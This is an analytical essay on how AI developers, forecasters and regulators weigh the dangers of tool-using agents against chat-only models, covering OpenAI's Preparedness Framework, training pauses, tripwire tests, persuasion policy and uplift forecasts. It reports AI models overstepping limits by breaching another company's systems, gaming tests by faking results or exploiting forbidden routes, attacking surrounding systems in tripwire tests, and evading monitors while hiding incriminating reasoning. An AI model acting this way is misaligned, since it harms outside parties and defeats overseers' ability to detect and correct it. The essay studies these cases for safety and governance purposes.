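The true chance is probably far lower for most incidents on METR's list, since an agent that fakes a test result can hardly hurt anyone outside the test. It could be higher for a breach of a hospital's or power company's network. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover whether the same agents would have done something more harmful if that had helped them pass.

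## How developers, forecasters and regulators have judged the difference

In December 2021, almost a year before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI published *WebGPT*, in which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text browser. They called the risk that the model would exploit real-world side-effects of its actions "very low". The model could affect the outside world only by sending queries to Bing and following existing links, and it seemed far too weak to gain further access.

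They also explained how this could change. People rated WebGPT's answers partly by the sources it quoted. If the model had been able to fill in online forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source. If it had done this by chance, training would probably have reinforced the behavior. Nakano and colleagues concluded that the burden of proof for web access should rise with a model's capabilities, "even at train time".

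### From a warning to a pause

The Hugging Face breach showed that neither reason for the low rating was still true by 2026. Training had also rewarded one of the models involved for reaching its goals in forbidden ways, much as the WebGPT researchers had feared.

After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training before resuming smaller-scale work. A large training run for future versions of its Astra model stayed on hold until 28 August.

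Astra's own test results led to a further restriction. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools.

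By then, OpenAI was treating training itself as a source of danger, as the WebGPT researchers had recommended. But a developer that bears the burden of proof must show that access is safe before granting it, and OpenAI began the two-week pause only after its agents had attacked another company.

Nakano and colleagues had also suggested "tripwire tests" to catch such behaviour early. OpenAI has since built similar tests from the hardest tasks in the benchmark behind the breach, giving models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. However, Astra completed more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks than Sol in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which suggests that a tripwire modelled on one known failure can easily miss another.

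### How a threshold becomes a decision

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI that improves AI. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

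OpenAI's staff first run automated tests, having chosen in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. To avoid underestimating an attacker, they test a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best harness available. A group of company leaders then weighs the scores and other evidence, such as expert assessments, and recommends what to do. OpenAI's top management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

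Under OpenAI's framework, confining a model to a chat window without tools counts as protection against the model's own actions, but not against a malicious user who only needs its advice. OpenAI may argue that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm because it lacks the access it would need. For malicious users, OpenAI lists three other arguments, which are that the model refuses to help, that monitoring catches the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

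A High rating in biology requires safeguards only against misuse. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Omitting the latter for biology makes sense if a person must do the laboratory work, but less sense if an agent can order materials or direct a robot.

### Judgements about advice

Five decisions from 2025 and 2026 show which kind of danger concerned the developers in each case.

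| Model | Developer's judgement | What the reasoning turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Might help people with basic training develop biological weapons | Text |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Treated as High in biology | Mainly text, although the product has tools |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Treated as High in cybersecurity | Tools and autonomy |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical in cybersecurity | Tools and autonomy |
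| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Reached the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not for novel ones | Mainly text |

Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 drew on a trial in which people wrote better plans with a model's help. The same reasoning would apply to a model that could only converse.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. ChatGPT agent can operate a browser, but its tools count toward this threshold only if they improve that help. OpenAI's biology tests do include some tool use, such as ordering materials online. Full autonomy is a criterion only at the Critical threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can complete the whole production of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention, or if its advice alone enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous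 new threat.

OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were common, which is a stricter standard than most uplift trials use. A control group using today's internet already gets some help from AI, so a trial could find little uplift even if AI as a whole had helped novices a great deal since 2021.

Both thresholds that Anthropic applied to Opus 5.5 concern help that a model gives to people. To help with a known weapon, a model may only have to explain and correct existing methods. A novel weapon requires new research, so tools for designing and checking biological molecules could make more difference in that case.

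### Judgements about action

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains the clearest statement from a developer that a conversation is the wrong test for an agent. The card reports how safely this programming model replied in conversations, but OpenAI says it does not believe those results reflect the model's real-world risk.

For the cyber rating, OpenAI relied on three tests in which the model used tools to solve professional hacking challenges, exploit weaknesses in web applications, and attack simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI regards passing them all as necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the tests leave out defenders and much of the disorder of real networks.

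Let π be the probability, before testing, that a model really has High capability, and f the chance that a model without it passes anyway. If every truly High model passes, the probability after a pass is

π / (π + (1 − π) · f).

With invented values of π = 0.2 and f = 0.3, the result is about 45 percent. A developer can reasonably require safeguards at that level of uncertainty, because omitting them by mistake could do far more harm than adding them unnecessarily.

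A small difference can decide a rating. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough for High. On the web application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent. The test has 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the gap is about three attempts in 102, which could easily be luck.

The public statements were less consistent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the model "hits" the High level, while the company said in its announcement that it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). *Model Evaluation*, an outside assessment by the security company Irregular, supports the more cautious wording. The model did well on narrow tasks but completed none of the scenarios in a benchmark of longer operations. Irregular calls the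 High rating a conservative posture.

OpenAI had much stronger evidence for Astra. In tests led by experts, the model found previously unknown weaknesses in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. It also scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known weaknesses into attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those weaknesses in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones, and Astra did much better than Sol on that too.

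The 2025 framework defines the Critical rating in terms of action, describing a "tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits such weaknesses without human intervention, or one that plans and carries out novel attacks when given only a general goal. OpenAI tests the model with tools, so selling it only as a chatbot would make it much less dangerous without changing its rating.

OpenAI's monitoring reflects this difference. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), whenever customers use Astra with tools, the company checks for signs of misalignment, which takes significant computing power. The monitors read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and can stop a task. But Astra puts less incriminating information in its reasoning than Sol did, and when testers told it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

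OpenAI also had to decide which safeguards were sufficient. The 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models, and required the company to halt development of such a model until it had specified them. In September 2026 OpenAI judged Astra's new safeguards sufficient, and it began releasing the model two days after announcing the rating. The company had therefore helped write the standard while it had a product that needed to meet it.

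### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In its first framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. The Critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and watch for violations after release.

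Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what earlier tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company says persuasion does not meet these criteria and that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions from society as a whole. This left advice on biological and chemical weapons as the main tracked danger from a model that only converses.

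An AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously thought the change was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon. The persuasion experiments partly support this view. Researchers can measure how far a conversation moves opinions, but nobody knows how to convert a ten-point shift on an opinion scale into a probability of thousands of deaths.

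The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that harmful persuasion might be impossible to reverse, since the people who would need to stop it could be among those persuaded. This is possible in principle, but it assumes effects far larger and more lasting than any researchers have measured. thezvi's better argument is that the framework is meant to track abilities before they become dangerous. OpenAI kept nuclear weapons and autonomous replication on a secondary list for further research, and could have put persuasion there too.

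Another critic, the policy researcher Courtney Radsch, questioned whether an average effect is the right measure. She told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, asked whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Fewer tests do make releases easier, but OpenAI did not drop every risk category that might slow it down. It kept cybersecurity, which later delayed Astra.

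OpenAI has since restored manipulation to its policies in a weaker form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The framework defines three capability levels for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and it calls OpenAI's approach to manipulation "exploratory". OpenAI still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand, although monitoring covers only people who use its own service.

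### What forecasters expected

Unlike developers testing their own models, forecasters can judge a risk without having anything to release. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked 77 people to predict the result of the eight-week laboratory trial with novices. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

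| Median prediction for completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median respondent expected models to more than double the success rate, but the models did not raise it at all. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it is for beginners. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that superforecasters judge such risks better than specialists.

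The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The definition includes laboratory accidents. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, a small change compared with the disagreement among respondents. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200.

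Parry and colleagues also asked what a more alarming result would mean. If 25 percent of novices with models succeeded instead of 5 percent, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If 50 percent succeeded, it would rise to 1.3 percent. Suppose that a share s of the risk grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays the same. The first answer then implies

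1 − s + 5s = 0.7 / 0.3,

so s is about one third, and the second answer gives nearly the same share. By this rough calculation, the respondents thought that most of the present risk comes from elsewhere, such as accidents or skilled attackers.

After seeing the result, the respondents expected 7 percent of novices with models to succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. These predictions are cautious given how quickly models' test scores have risen. They are about novices who consult a model and do the work themselves, so they don't measure how much more dangerous the respondents would consider an agent.

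### Official reports and rules

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats agents as a heightened risk because they act autonomously, which gives people less chance to intervene before a failure does harm. It is more reserved about manipulation. It finds that AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that its use for manipulation was not yet widespread. Later experiments, in which models persuaded people better than expert debaters did, suggest that the report understates how persuasive models can be, but they do not change its finding about how widely models are used for manipulation.

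The European Union's *Code of Practice* counts tools as both a capability and an affordance. When the code was a draft, some members of the European Parliament complained that it made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final version lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers must always assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This explains why manipulation appears in OpenAI's governance framework but not in its Preparedness Framework.

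The legal rules also apply to smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI's governance framework covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent that disabled one hospital's equipment could fall under the governance framework but not the Preparedness Framework.

### What the makers of agents disclose

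Rules and company policies for models cover only part of an agent, because another company often builds the harness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of them, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had safety documents specific to the agent, while developers reported results from capability tests for nine.

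The index counts only what companies publish. Staufer and colleagues did not run their own tests on the agents, and only four companies replied with substantive comments, so some of the 25 agents may have gone through tests that nobody outside the companies has seen. The data end in December 2025.

Almost all the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish safety results. But a model's developer cannot test every set of tools a customer might attach, and the customer usually cannot inspect the model. Leon Staufer told Free Malaysia Today that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools and memory as well as from the underlying model. Perplexity's Comet, an agent that controls a web browser, works at the highest level of autonomy in the index, yet the researchers found no safety evaluation of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has its own safety document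 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a purchase.

### Judgements by companies with something to sell

A developer's statement that its model is safe deserves less weight than an admission that it may be dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company calls a safe model safe 95 percent of the time and a dangerous model safe 60 percent of the time, and otherwise gives a warning. Its reassurance then raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of about 1.6 (0.95 / 0.60), while a warning raises the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 8 (0.40 / 0.05).

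A warning is less informative if it also attracts customers. Announcing that a model can break into well-protected systems advertises its power to buyers and may impress investors. If the company in the example warned about 20 percent of its safe models, a warning would only double the odds of danger. Delaying a product is a more credible signal because the company loses sales while competitors continue. OpenAI's pauses and its limits on Astra's cyber abilities are therefore better evidence of real concern than the word "Critical". They are weaker evidence that the remaining safeguards are adequate, since OpenAI itself decided when to resume.

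Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm this, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI, called the revised policy a sign of a race to the bottom. The conditions would slow such a race, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.
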